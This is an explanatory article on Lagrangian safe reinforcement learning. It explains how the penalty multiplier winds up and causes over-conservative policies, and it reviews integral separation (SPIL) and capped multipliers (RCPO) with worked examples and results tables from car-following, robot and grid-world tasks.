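# Multiplier windup, clipping and over-conservative collapse in Lagrangian safe reinforcement learning

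## Constrained reinforcement learning, its multiplier and integrator windup

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as the program that steers a robot, adjusts its policy (the rule that picks its actions) by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which measures harm, and requires the agent to keep it below a limit. The Lagrangian method, a very common way to do this, multiplies the cost by a weight called the multiplier and subtracts the result from the reward. The training program raises the multiplier while the cost is above the limit and lowers it while the cost is below.

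Lagrangian methods can fail through multiplier windup. Because the multiplier adds up past violations, many violations early in training can push it far above the level the task needs, and it then comes down slowly. Meanwhile, the agent learns mostly to avoid cost and may stop earning reward altogether. Control engineers call the same effect integrator windup.

### The constrained problem

The usual formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for every step. The constrained version adds a cost for every step and a limit on the total. Write J_R for the policy's return, meaning the total reward it can expect over one episode (a single run of the task), and J_C for the total cost it can expect. The problem is then

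maximize J_R over all policies, subject to J_C ≤ d,

where d is the cost limit.

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) tests new rules for the multiplier in Safety Gym, a suite of simulated robot tasks. In the simplest task, a small robot crosses an open floor to a goal. Each time it arrives, a new goal appears at a random spot, until 1,000 time steps have passed. Hazards are scattered across the floor, often between the robot and the goal. If each step in a hazard has a cost of 1 and d = 25, the robot may spend, on average, 25 of its 1,000 steps in hazards. Driving straight at every goal earns the most reward but breaks the limit, while taking wide detours around every hazard keeps within the limit but wastes time. The best permitted policy will usually lie in between and use most of the 25 steps on the shortcuts that save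 the most time.

### The multiplier and its update

The Lagrangian method replaces the constrained problem with an unconstrained one, whose objective is

J_R − λ(J_C − d), with λ ≥ 0.

Here λ is the multiplier. At λ = 0 the hazards have no effect on training. At λ = 2 a step in a hazard cancels two points of reward, so the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned price of violating the constraint. The best multiplier, λ*, is the value at which the best policy for this weighted objective also solves the constrained problem. Below λ*, the robot still scores higher on the weighted objective by breaking the limit. Above λ*, it stays further under the limit than it needs to, which reduces its reward without improving compliance. If the robot would stay under 25 without any penalty, λ* is 0.

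The approach predates deep learning. In *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, Altman (1998) studied it for processes with countably many states and showed that the classes of process he treated have no duality gap, meaning that the best return the constrained problem allows equals the value that the best choice of multiplier yields. The constrained problem can then be solved by finding λ* and a corresponding policy.

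Nobody knows λ* in advance, and it has no natural scale. Stooke and colleagues point out that multiplying every reward by a constant leaves the best policy unchanged and multiplies λ* by the same constant. Whether a multiplier is too high or too low therefore depends on λ*. A multiplier of 10 is far too high if λ* = 2, but too low in the same task with rewards ten times larger, where λ* = 20.

Practical algorithms therefore search for the policy and the multiplier together. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, a page in the documentation of a software library for safe reinforcement learning, sets out the usual loop. The agent runs some episodes, the algorithm improves the policy on the weighted objective, and then the multiplier changes by the rule

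λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)),

where η is a step size. The slope of the penalty λ(J_C − d) with respect to λ is J_C − d, so the rule climbs the slope of the penalty; hence the name gradient-ascent update. The max stops λ from going negative, which would pay the robot to enter hazards.

An integral controller sets its output in proportion to the running sum of past errors. Gradient ascent on λ does the same, because as long as λ stays above zero, it equals its starting value plus η times the sum of every J_C − d so far.

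That running sum, the integral term, removes the error that would otherwise remain at convergence, according to *Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian for Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which also reads the Lagrangian method as an integral controller. If the robot's cost settled at 27, the sum would keep growing until the penalty pushed the cost down to 25, so a steady-state violation (one that persists after training has settled) cannot last. The same growth also causes windup.

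### Windup in a car and in a learning agent

Cruise control is an example of the effect. *Cruise control* (Murray and Åström, 2019) simulates a car whose controller is set to hold 20 metres per second. The controller sets the throttle from the current speed error and the accumulated error, and the throttle can range only from 0 (closed) to 1 (fully open). On a 4-degree hill, the throttle rises from 0.17 to almost 1, the speed drops by less than 1 metre per second, and the car is back at its set speed after 20 seconds.

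A 6-degree hill is too steep for that. The throttle reaches 1 and stays there, and engineers say that the actuator, the part that carries out the command, has saturated. The car is still too slow, so the accumulated error keeps growing and the controller commands more than full throttle, which has no further effect. When the car regains its set speed, the accumulated error is so large that the controller still commands full throttle, and the car goes too fast until the excess is gone. This is integrator windup, in which an integral term grows well past what the present error calls for and takes a long time to come back.

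Murray and Åström's second controller protects against windup by multiplying the difference between the throttle it demanded and the throttle the car applied by a gain, then feeding the result back into the accumulator. The accumulated error drops as soon as the demand exceeds 1, so the controller can ease off soon after the speed error changes sign. Engineers call any rule of this kind anti-windup.

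In a learning agent, saturation occurs in the policy update, which can change the policy only by a limited amount. Some algorithms impose such a limit deliberately. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), for example, restricts how far each update may move the policy. A robot that has learned to dash through hazards needs many updates to unlearn the habit, however large λ becomes. During those updates, J_C − d stays positive and the sum grows.

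Windup requires the policy to lag behind the multiplier. If the algorithm found the best policy for every new value of λ, the cost would fall to the limit or below as soon as λ passed λ*, and λ could overshoot by at most one update. Stooke and colleagues note that real algorithms only partially optimize the policy at each iteration, and that convergence proofs for Lagrangian methods require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy. A multiplier slow enough for the proofs would hardly wind up, but the agent might go through many violating policies before the penalty took full effect.

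### Why the multiplier falls more slowly than it rises

The cruise controller can at least run down its accumulated error quickly if the car goes much too fast. The multiplier has no such freedom, because cost cannot fall below zero. Since J_C ≥ 0, the error J_C − d is never less than −d, and so

λ_new ≥ λ_old − ηd.

No update can lower λ by more than ηd. In the other direction the only bound is the worst cost an episode can produce. The example robot can spend all 1,000 steps in hazards, which would raise λ by 975η in one update, 39 times the largest possible fall. Once the robot meets its limit, the multiplier must unwind, that is, fall back to λ*, and this takes at least

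(λ − λ*) / (ηd) updates.

Take η = 0.01, d = 25 and λ* = 2, and start λ at zero. For ten updates, an untrained robot spends 125 steps per episode in hazards. Each update adds 0.01 × (125 − 25) = 1, so λ reaches 10. Suppose the robot then stops moving and its cost drops to zero. Each update now subtracts 0.01 × 25 = 0.25, so λ takes 32 updates to fall back to 2.

With a strict limit of d = 1, λ climbs only slightly faster, at 1.24 per update, and reaches 12.4. Its descent is 25 times slower, at 0.01 per update, so removing the excess of 10.4 takes 1,040 updates. For comparison, OmniSafe's sample configuration makes 500 multiplier updates in total, one for each batch of 20,000 time steps in a 10-million-step run.

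| Cost limit d | λ after ten updates at cost 125 | Largest fall per update | Updates needed to reach λ* = 2 | Share of a 500-update run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10 | 0.25 | 32 | 6% |
| 10 | 11.5 | 0.10 | 95 | 19% |
| 1 | 12.4 | 0.01 | 1,040 | 208% |

Under the strictest limit, the multiplier would need more than the whole training run to come back down after the ten bad updates at the start. The table keeps λ* at 2 in every row to isolate the effect of d. In a real task, a stricter limit would tend to raise λ*, which would shorten the descent somewhat.

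These figures are a best case, because λ falls at the full rate only if the cost is exactly zero. If a robot keeps its cost at 20 under a limit of 25, λ falls by 0.05 per update and needs 160 updates to clear the same excess. This slower fall does little harm, because the robot is already using most of its allowance. The harm comes when the cost is zero and λ takes too long to fall even at the full rate.

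Reducing the step size η shortens the descent less than proportionally, because it slows both the climb and the descent. If λ* were zero, the descent would take at least the sum of past violations divided by d, here 1,000/25 = 40 updates, for any η. With λ* = 2, halving η to 0.005 lowers the peak to 5 and shortens the descent from 32 updates to 24. Even this gain assumes that the robot still stops violating the constraint after ten updates, and a weaker penalty would probably delay this change.

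The asymmetry is worst when the limit is close to zero. *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian* (2021) uses a constraint that the agent must stay safe with probability at least 0.999. An unsafe starting policy can miss that target by a wide margin, but a perfectly safe policy exceeds it by only 0.001, so the integral term can shrink by no more than 0.001 at each update. If the chance of failure is the cost and 0.001 is the limit, the largest possible rise is 999 times the largest possible fall, the same ratio as for the robot with d = 1.

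Measured multipliers can show the fast rise and slow fall expected from the bound. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plots the mean multiplier per episode for a Lagrangian method, A-Lag, on the training tasks of several environments, with three random seeds. The mean peaks within the first three episodes in the navigation and velocity tasks and around the tenth in DarkRoom, then declines slowly. The peaks reach only 0.25 to 0.46 of each environment's upper bound on the multiplier, so on average the multiplier is not clipped. The curves are consistent with windup but don't prove it, because the multiplier also declines slowly when a healthy policy keeps its cost just under the limit, and an average over many tasks doesn't distinguish the two cases.

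### What a high multiplier does to learning

A multiplier above λ* distorts the objective, and a common rescaling adds to the effect. Large values of λ produce large parameter changes that can destabilize training, so Stooke and colleagues divide the objective by 1 + λ, which gives the reward weight 1/(1+λ) and the cost weight λ/(1+λ). If λ* = 2, these weights should be 1/3 and 2/3. At λ = 10 they are 1/11 and 10/11, so the reward has just over a quarter of the weight it should have.

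At λ = 10, cost has ten times the weight of reward with or without the division by 1 + λ. But the division shrinks the reward signal to one eleventh of its size, even when the robot incurs no cost.

The weight on reward also recovers late. Halfway through the descent of λ from 10 to 2, after 16 of the 32 updates, λ is 6 and the weight has risen from 0.091 to 0.143, about a fifth of the way back to 0.333.

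If this goes on long enough, it results in over-conservative collapse, in which the policy stays far below the limit, earns little reward and no longer explores. The example robot parks in an empty corner, uses none of its 25 permitted steps and reaches no goals. Windup is one of several causes. A badly chosen starting value can have the same effect without a single violation, since a λ that starts at 10 has as far to fall as one that rose to 10. OmniSafe's documentation cautions that a large initial λ or a large η can leave the agent with low reward, and that small values can leave it violating the constraint. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a later benchmark suite, similarly advises that a higher initial multiplier makes exploration safer but may interfere with completing the task.

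Collapse can outlast the high multiplier that caused it because of how these agents explore. For continuous actions such as steering, the policy is commonly a bell curve. The network outputs the curve's mean and spread, and the agent samples its action from it. The spread makes the agent try new actions, and the algorithm learns only from actions the agent has tried.

While λ is high, most departures from the parked position bring either heavily weighted cost or progress that counts for little, so training can narrow the spread of the robot's actions around staying parked. When λ has returned to 2, the objective again favours driving to the goal, but the robot almost never draws the sequence of actions it would need to learn this. The update rule lowers λ automatically, but the spread widens again only if some of the few bold actions the robot still draws improve the objective, or if the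 algorithm rewards randomness directly.

This last step is inferred from the mechanism, and direct tests of it are hard to find. Stooke and colleagues discuss learning curves for cost, return and the multiplier, but not for the policy's randomness. A convincing test would track the policy's entropy (the standard measure of how random its actions are) before, during and after a period of high λ, and check whether reward recovers when λ comes back down or only when entropy recovers.

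The nearest documented case concerns a different quantity, the mean action. *Trajectory Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning in High-Level Action Spaces* (Williams, Schlossman and colleagues, 2021) uses "action windup" for a mean action that drifts so far past the actuator's limits that the agent effectively stops exploring. This supports the general point that a policy gradient can push an agent to where its own samples no longer help it learn, but it doesn't show how often a high multiplier does this.

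Some algorithms already discourage the policy from losing its randomness. PPO's usual objective, for example, includes an entropy bonus. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023) describes a stricter version, which sets a minimum on the policy's entropy alongside the cost limit and adjusts the entropy weight automatically. This minimum should keep a parked robot exploring while λ falls, but it also makes the robot act somewhat randomly near hazards, which uses up part of the cost budget.

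### Windup and ordinary oscillation

Lagrangian methods have a better-known fault, in which the cost repeatedly swings above and below the limit d. Stooke and colleagues saw oscillation, or overshoot with slow settling, in a majority of Safety Gym environments. This also comes from integration. The multiplier λ rises for as long as the cost is above d, so it peaks when the cost falls back to d. By then λ is too high, so the cost keeps falling below d, and λ decreases until the cost rises back to d. The multiplier therefore lags the cost by a quarter of a cycle, and Stooke and colleagues show this 90-degree shift in training curves from a four-legged robot with a cost limit of 200.

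Their mathematics makes the comparison with a spring explicit. Let x stand for the policy's parameters, f(x) for the quantity to minimize and g(x) for the constraint error, and let λ change at the rate αg(x). Differentiating the equation for x once more gives

ẍ + Aẋ + αg(x)∇g = 0,

the equation of a damped oscillator. The matrix A, which combines the curvatures of f and λg, supplies the damping. Platt and Barr had shown in 1988 that such a system settles on a solution that satisfies the constraint if A is positive definite, though it may swing on the way there.

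This equation sets no lower bound on g, and this is where oscillation and windup differ. In an ordinary oscillation, the error changes sign regularly, its positive and negative stretches roughly cancel, and the average cost lies near the limit. In windup, the cost stays at or near zero for a long stretch, so the error stays near −d and the average cost lies well under the limit. The size of the limit affects which of the two appears. At the same step size, the multiplier can fall eight times as fast with d = 200 as with d = 25, which may be why the four-legged robot's curves swing instead of flattening out. An oscillation begins to turn into windup when its troughs reach zero cost, because λ can then fall no faster.

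Reducing oscillation does not necessarily fix windup. Stooke and colleagues found that a larger step size made the swings in cost smaller and shorter until they vanished, but it also reduced the return. In the case they examined closely, the weight on cost was jumping between its extremes from one update to the next. *Safety-Gymnasium* warns that a high learning rate for the multiplier causes excessive oscillation, which fits their result if the warning refers to oscillation in the multiplier rather than the cost. The proportional term that Stooke and colleagues add to the update damps the swings but leaves the integral term in place. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) also targets oscillation, using a controller that estimates and compensates for disturbances. An integral term that has already grown too large still has to come down, and the cost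 limit d restricts how fast it can fall unless another rule reduces it.

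## Integral separation in a car-following task (2021)

Baiyu Peng and colleagues at Tsinghua University isolated windup by training two versions of the same algorithm that differ only in how the multiplier's integral term may grow. They presented the work at a conference in July 2021 as *Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian for Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. They extended it in *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian*, a journal article that appeared online in 2022. They call the method SPIL, for separated proportional-integral Lagrangian, in both papers.

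### The task

A simulated car follows another whose speed varies at random. Every tenth of a second the follower picks an acceleration between −4 and 3 metres per second squared. Driving fast and close behind reduces wind drag, so each step earns a reward of

0.2v − 0.1g − 0.02a²,

where v is the follower's speed in metres per second, g is the gap in metres and a is the acceleration. The formula contains no penalty for a crash, and a gap below zero would even raise the reward, so only the constraint keeps the cars apart.

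The constraint requires the gap to stay above 2 metres for 40 steps (four seconds) with a probability of at least 90% in one version of the task and 99.9% in the other. The journal article uses this type of constraint, called a chance constraint, instead of a limit on expected cost because a policy that meets an expected-cost limit may still exceed it in roughly half of its runs.

The problem still fits the cost-and-limit framework. If every run in which the gap shrinks to 2 metres or less has a cost of 1, then J_C is the probability of failure and d is 0.1 or 0.001. If p is the probability of staying safe, the error J_C − d equals the target minus p. The algorithm estimates p at each iteration by simulating 4,096 runs and counting the safe ones. Under the 99.9% target, at most four of the 4,096 runs may fail.

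### Two terms in the multiplier

SPIL starts from a proportional-integral controller. With Δ for the error, each iteration computes

I ← max(0, I + Δ)

λ ← max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I),

where K_P = 15 and K_I = 0.6 in the car task. The proportional term, K_P Δ, follows the present error and vanishes with it. The integral term is the running sum that removes any steady-state violation. With K_P = 0 the rule reduces to the gradient-ascent update. With K_I = 0 it becomes what Peng and colleagues call the penalty method, in which the multiplier depends only on the current violation.

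The algorithm then moves the policy along the gradient of the reward plus λ times the gradient of the safe probability, and divides the whole update by 1 + λ. A gradient is the direction of change in the policy that raises a quantity fastest. Counting safe runs gives no usable gradient, because a tiny change in the policy usually doesn't change the count. The algorithm therefore replaces the yes-or-no test of each step with a smooth function and differentiates that function through the known equations of motion.

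### Why a 99.9% target is the worst case

Suppose the starting policy is safe in only 20% of runs for ten iterations. With a 99.9% target, the error is 0.799 per iteration, so the integral reaches 7.99. If the policy then becomes perfectly safe, the error is only −0.001, so the integral takes 7,990 iterations to return to zero.

| Target | Error at 20% safety | Integral after ten iterations | Error at 100% safety | Iterations to drain |
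|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.7 | 7.0 | −0.1 | 70 |
| 99% | 0.79 | 7.9 | −0.01 | 790 |
| 99.9% | 0.799 | 7.99 | −0.001 | 7,990 |

The multiplier's climb is nearly the same in all three rows, but its descent differs by a factor of more than 100. This is the general bound on unwinding, applied to a limit close to zero.

The proportional term does little to lower λ at the strictest target. Once the policy is perfectly safe, the term lowers λ by 15 × 0.1 = 1.5 under the 90% target, and λ reaches zero after about 45 iterations. Under the 99.9% target, the term lowers λ by only 0.015. The integral alone then keeps λ at about 4.8, and λ falls by 0.0006 with each further iteration.

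The drain reaches even this rate only if every simulated run is safe. One failure among the 4,096 runs slows it by about a quarter, and four failures almost stop it.

### The separation rule

Integral separation is a technique from industrial control that takes the integrator out of the loop while the error is large. SPIL multiplies the error by a factor K_S before adding it to the integral:

I ← max(0, I + K_S Δ).

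The factor depends on the size of the error, with thresholds at ε₁ = 0.2 and ε₂ = 0.05 and an intermediate value of β = 0.3.

| Error Δ | K_S | Safety under the 99.9% target | Safety under the 90% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 or less, including negative errors | 1 | 94.9% or more | 85% or more |
| Above 0.05, up to 0.2 | 0.3 | 79.9% to 94.9% | 70% to 85% |
| Above 0.2 | 0 | Below 79.9% | Below 70% |

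In the worked example, ten iterations at 20% safety now leave the integral at zero. The proportional term still acts in full and sets λ at about 12, so the penalty is strong while the policy is unsafe. When the policy becomes safe, the penalty disappears along with the error.

The formula limits windup but does not eliminate it. If the policy next spends ten iterations at 90% safety and five at 97%, the integral grows by about 0.30 and then 0.15. This adds less than 0.3 to the multiplier, but the integral still needs about 440 iterations to return to zero. A policy that stays at 96% safety for 100 iterations would add 3.9 to the integral, because the rule integrates an error of 0.039 in full. Integral separation prevents a few very unsafe iterations from making the integral large, but a long run of small violations still can, and the rule does not speed up the integral's decrease afterward.

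The introductions of both papers describe a slightly different rule, in which the integrator switches off when the integral value is large. This would act like a cap on I. In the formulas and algorithm listings, the switch depends on the error instead. The difference matters in the last example, where a cap on I would stop the growth and SPIL's rule would not.

### The ablation

To test the effect of integral separation, Peng and colleagues picked five random seeds whose starting policies were safe less than half the time, then trained under the 99.9% target with and without separation. Without it, the integral shot up at the start and the policy quickly became 100% safe. The integral then fell very slowly, and the policy stayed conservative for a long time and earned little reward. With separation, the integral did not overshoot, and the policy earned more reward while meeting the constraint.

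Both papers show these results only as plots, without a table of final rewards, so the exact size of the gain is not available. The conference paper's curves cover 800 iterations, and its integral axis runs from 0 to 8. The integral can fall by at most 0.001 per iteration, or 0.8 over the whole plot, so any run that winds up well beyond 0.8 must still have a large integral when the plot ends.

This comparison is strong evidence for the mechanism, because the proportional term, the learning rates and the task are the same on both sides. SPIL's policy is deterministic and learns from the equations of motion, not from random trial actions, so the weight on safety was enough to keep the reward down without any loss of exploration.

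The conference paper's algorithm rescales the safety gradient to the same length as the reward gradient before combining them, which would make the conservatism more persistent. When the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, they cancel at λ = 1. For any λ above 1, a small enough step always raises safety, whatever it does to the reward. In the worked example, λ would remain above 1 for about 6,300 iterations. The journal article's update formula omits this rescaling, although its coefficients are the same and its results are nearly the same.

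Peng and colleagues deliberately chose seeds with bad starts for the ablation, and they warn that its curves are not comparable with those of their main experiment. The ablation therefore doesn't show how often an ordinary start would cause this much windup.

Windup should be worse when a policy learns more slowly, because the integral has more time to grow before the policy becomes safe. The journal article also trains a version of SPIL that estimates the safety gradient with PPO instead of the equations of motion. The original reaches the required safety within about 250 iterations, at least five times faster than the PPO version. Both versions use integral separation, so the comparison does not measure the effect of slower learning on windup.

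### Baselines and sensitivity

The main experiment compares SPIL with the penalty method and the ordinary Lagrangian method, averaging five runs for each. The penalty method did not fully meet the targets at either setting. With K_P = 12 the multiplier was too weak, and with K_P = 80 it oscillated, especially at the 90% target. Both faults follow from the formula. The penalty vanishes when the error does, so it can hold the policy in place only if some error remains. If the task needed λ = 2, the violation would settle at 2/12, or 17 percentage points, with K_P = 12 and at 2.5 points with K_P = 80. But with K_P = 80, a one-point change in safety moves λ by 0.8, so small changes in the policy produce large changes in the objective.

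The Lagrangian method roughly met both targets but oscillated at 90%. SPIL met both without periodic swings and earned more reward than the Lagrangian method. The weaker penalty earned even more but broke the constraint. The paper again gives only curves for these comparisons.

The baseline comparison is weaker evidence about windup than the ablation. The Lagrangian method used K_I = 18, thirty times SPIL's value, because it diverged at 0.6 in an early test and performed best at 18. It also lacked the proportional term. Its lower reward could come from windup, oscillation or both. If it had gone through the ten unsafe iterations of the worked example, λ would have reached about 144, and the integral would still have taken 7,990 iterations to drain.

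SPIL has more settings to tune than the method it replaces, so Peng and colleagues varied three of them one at a time, with five runs for each value, and reported numerical results.

| Setting varied | Values tried | Average reward | Average safety (target 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| K_P | 3.75 to 60 | 21.49 to 23.01 | 88.2% to 91.6% |
| K_I | 0.15 to 2.4 | 21.60 to 23.01 | 89.0% to 90.5% |
| β | 0.1 to 0.5 | 21.25 to 23.01 | 89.9% to 90.8% |

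The reported worst loss is 1.8% in safety and 6.5% in reward. The reward figure is a little too low, since the reward of 21.25 at β = 0.2 is 7.6% below the best. Six of the 13 distinct settings end slightly under the 90% target. At K_P = 60, safety varies by 6.6 points either way, so some runs were much less safe than the average. A few entries differ between the papers. With K_I = 0.3, for example, average safety is 89.96% in the conference paper and 89.0% in the journal article.

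At the 90% target, the method mostly tolerates fourfold changes in either coefficient. Integral separation matters least at this target, because a wound-up integral drains within tens of iterations. The table keeps ε₁ and ε₂ fixed, although these thresholds determine when the integrator switches off. The method's robustness has not been tested at 99.9%, the target it was designed for.

### The robot test

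Peng and colleagues also trained a policy for a wheeled robot and ran it on the real machine. The robot had to follow a straight line at 0.3 metres per second while another robot moved around it unpredictably. The safety constraint treated each robot as a circle with a radius of 0.4 metres, so the two would touch when their centres were 0.8 metres apart. The centres had to stay more than 0.9 metres apart throughout 25 steps of 0.4 seconds, with a probability of at least 99%.

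The same policy handled five scenarios. It steered around a slow obstacle, stopped to let a faster one pass, and went around a third on the right. In the last two scenarios, the experimenters drove the obstacle at the robot or used it to block the way back to the line, and the robot still avoided a collision. The paper reports these runs only as plots of paths, speeds and distances. According to the caption, the robot kept the specified distance most of the time. Five runs are too few to confirm a 99% probability.

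The test also provides little evidence about integral separation, because K_I was too small for windup to do much harm. With K_P = 60 and K_I = 0.02, ten iterations at 20% safety would have added only 0.02 × 7.9 = 0.16 to the multiplier even without separation, compared with 47 from the proportional term. The test does show that a policy trained this way can transfer from a rough model to a physical robot.

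### When the integral never switches on

With integral separation and the 99.9% target, only the proportional term acts while safety is below 79.9%. If that term is too weak to raise safety above this threshold, the integral term never switches on, and the policy can stay unsafe indefinitely.

At the threshold, where the error is 0.2, the proportional term supplies λ = 15 × 0.2 = 3. The policy therefore stalls if a multiplier of 3 cannot hold it at 79.9% safety. In a hypothetical task where the policy settles at 50% safety with no penalty and gains 6 points for every unit of λ, it would need λ of about 8.3 to reach 99.9%. Under SPIL's settings it would settle at 73.6%, where the error is 0.263 and the proportional term supplies λ = 3.94, just enough to keep it there. Random variation would not carry it to the threshold, which is more than 6 points away, because the sampling error in 4,096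 runs is only about 0.7 points.

The ordinary integral would have kept growing until λ reached 8.3, so in this example integral separation turns a temporary violation into a steady-state one. Doubling K_P to 30 would fix this example, because the policy would reach 82% and the integral would start to grow. But a user would need some idea of λ* to choose K_P, and multiplying every reward by ten would bring the stall back.

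Control engineers know the general problem. In *Handin 4*, an exercise sheet from the control department of Lund University's engineering faculty (LTH), students must find a counterexample to methods that suspend integration when the error is large, where the system settles with a nonzero error. Applying this to SPIL is an inference from its formula. Neither SPIL paper reports a stall, and some of their evidence suggests that the car task is not prone to one. At K_P = 3.75 the proportional term supplies only 0.75 at the threshold, yet those runs averaged 89.5% safety against a target of 90%. The rescaled gradients in the conference paper also help, because with them any multiplier above 1 is enough to raise safety.

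The journal article's convergence proof does not cover a stalled policy. The proof extends the damped-oscillator analysis of Stooke and colleagues and shows that the system's energy keeps falling until the policy reaches a local optimum that satisfies the constraint. The proportional term helps by adding damping along the safety gradient. The proof requires exact estimates and a start close to that optimum, in a region where K_S = 1 throughout. Peng and colleagues justify the last condition by noting that separation acts mainly early in training, when safety is low, but a stalled policy never leaves that stage.

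### Later uses of the idea

The same laboratory, iDLab, lists SPIL among the algorithms in *GOPS* (2022), its software for industrial control. This makes the method easier to use but does not test it independently. No other group appears to have repeated the ablation or varied the two thresholds.

Later papers describe the same problem but fix it differently. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) also warns about combining a tight constraint with an unsafe starting policy, but it replaces the running sum with a weighted average. *BCPPO* (2026) blocks the integral when the multiplier would go beyond its bounds, not when the error is large. While the multiplier is below its upper bound, a policy with a large error therefore keeps accumulating pressure to become safe, which SPIL's rule prevents.

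## A capped multiplier: Reward Constrained Policy Optimization (2018)

Integral separation restricts when the multiplier's running sum may grow, but not how large it may become. A cap, λ_max, limits the size directly. The update rule becomes

λ ← min(λ_max, max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))).

The update rule projects λ onto the interval from 0 to λ_max, replacing any value outside the interval with the nearest value inside. It discards the excess instead of storing it, so even after a long run of violations, λ starts to fall as soon as the cost drops below the limit.

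Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, included this projection in an algorithm they call RCPO.

### The penalized reward and three learning speeds

RCPO subtracts the penalty from the reward at every step, so the agent learns from r − λc, where r is the step's reward and c its cost. A second network, the critic, learns to predict how much penalized reward is still to come, and RCPO uses these predictions to improve the policy.

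This kind of critic needs a quantity that adds up step by step. Some constraints, such as a limit on the average torque (turning force) of a robot's motors over an episode, don't have that form. RCPO therefore trains the critic on a substitute, a discounted sum of the step costs in which later steps count for less. It still updates λ from the true constraint, measured on sampled episodes, so λ keeps rising while the true cost exceeds the limit, even if a poor substitute misdirects the policy.

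The critic learns fastest, the policy more slowly and λ slowest, so the critic can settle while the policy barely changes, and the policy can settle while λ barely changes. The proof requires the ratio of λ's step size to the policy's to shrink to zero.

The experiments only loosely follow this scheme. In the robot tasks, the step size is 0.0003 for the policy and 0.0000005 for λ, a ratio of 600 that stays almost constant during training. The critic's step size is half the policy's, although the theory requires it to be larger.

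### What the convergence proof needs from the cap

If the policy converges for each value of λ, then λ rises when the cost J_C is above the limit d and falls when J_C is below d. It can therefore settle only at a value where the cost equals the limit, at zero with the cost below the limit, or at λ_max with the cost above the limit.

The convergence argument needs λ to stay bounded, which a finite cap λ_max ensures. But the cap can also let the algorithm converge to a policy that violates the constraint. With a finite λ_max, Tessler and colleagues prove only convergence.

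To guarantee compliance, "Reward Constrained Policy Optimization" sets λ_max to infinity and assumes that every local minimum of the cost meets the limit. A local minimum is a policy whose cost no small change can reduce. As λ grows, the penalty dominates the reward and the policy moves toward such a minimum, which meets the limit by assumption. If the assumption fails, according to the paper, the constraint only regularizes the policy, meaning that it discourages cost without enforcing the limit, and λ_max sets the maximum regularization.

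The theorem that guarantees compliance does not require the cap, so in this proof the slow multiplier updates prevent windup, not the cap.

### The 2018 experiments

The first test was a grid world where a rover travels from the top left corner to the top right, past rocks. The shortest paths pass the most rocks, and 5% of moves go in a random direction. Each step reduces the reward by 0.01, and hitting a rock ends the episode. One version limited the probability of a crash to 1%, and the other to 50%. RCPO converged faster than a Lagrangian method without the critic's stand-in penalty, and its results varied less. *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (2019) later reran RCPO as a baseline on a small version of the grid, where its final reward was slightly above −0.17.

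The rover's multiplier λ started at 0.6 with a step size of 0.000025. Under the 1% limit, a crash-free update lowers λ by 0.00000025, so λ would need 2.4 million updates to fall to zero, and the starting value was in effect a floor. The rover started some episodes from random squares, especially early in training, so the test was weak evidence on whether a high multiplier stops exploration.

The second test used six simulated robots that had to move while keeping average torque below 25% of the maximum. Tessler and colleagues trained each robot with PPO for a million time steps and compared RCPO with fixed values of λ. The table gives average torque, then reward.

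| Robot | λ = 0 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 100 | RCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4%, 94.4 | 32.8%, 16.5 | 2.4%, 11.7 | 24%, 72.7 |
| Walker2d | 24.6%, 3,364.1 | 13.6%, 823.5 | 17.8%, 266.1 | 25.2%, 591.6 |
| Hopper | 31.5%, 2,610.7 | 15.7%, 865.9 | 14.3%, 329.4 | 26%, 1,138.5 |
| Humanoid | 28.6%, 617.1 | 28.5%, 1,151.8 | 30.5%, 119.4 | 24.3%, 606.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 37.8%, 2,989.5 | 13.9%, −0.4 | 13.9%, −2.4 | 26.7%, 1,547.1 |
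| Ant | 36.7%, 1,313.1 | 16.6%, 1,012.2 | 16.7%, 957.2 | 15.2%, 1,031.5 |

Tessler and colleagues describe RCPO's policies as feasible or nearly feasible and, except on Walker2d, better than the fixed-penalty policies that met the limit. Three of the six RCPO policies exceed the limit, by 0.2 to 1.7 percentage points. On Walker2d, the agent trained without a penalty met the limit and earned almost six times RCPO's reward. An early penalty may have steered RCPO toward a poor gait, but the paper does not report how λ changed during training, so this is a guess.

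These are early results, so they are not a guide to how the method compares with current ones. They also don't test the cap. The paper gives no value for λ_max, and its detailed algorithm listing only keeps λ from going below zero. A cap could hardly have mattered in the robot tasks. If torque runs from 0 to 1, the error is at most 0.75, so λ could not exceed 0.375 even with an update at each of the million time steps.

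The fixed-penalty runs are more informative, because a multiplier stuck at its cap acts as a fixed penalty. In HalfCheetah, λ = 0.1 produced over-conservative collapse, with the robot using little more than half its torque allowance and earning no reward. The same λ left Swimmer well over the limit. A cap of 0.1 would therefore have been high enough to permit collapse in HalfCheetah and probably too low to enforce the limit in Swimmer.

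### How large the cap must be

A cap should be at least λ*, which nobody knows in advance, but one strictly safe policy is enough to bound it. Suppose some policy earns a return of J_safe and has a cost of at most d − ξ, so it meets the limit with a margin of at least ξ. Let J* be the best return the limit permits.

At λ*, the best score on the weighted objective equals J*, because the problem has no duality gap. The safe policy cannot score higher than the best, so

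J* ≥ J_safe + λ*ξ,

and therefore

λ* ≤ (J* − J_safe)/ξ.

With J* = 30, J_safe = 5 and ξ = 10, the bound is 2.5. With ξ = 1, it is 25.

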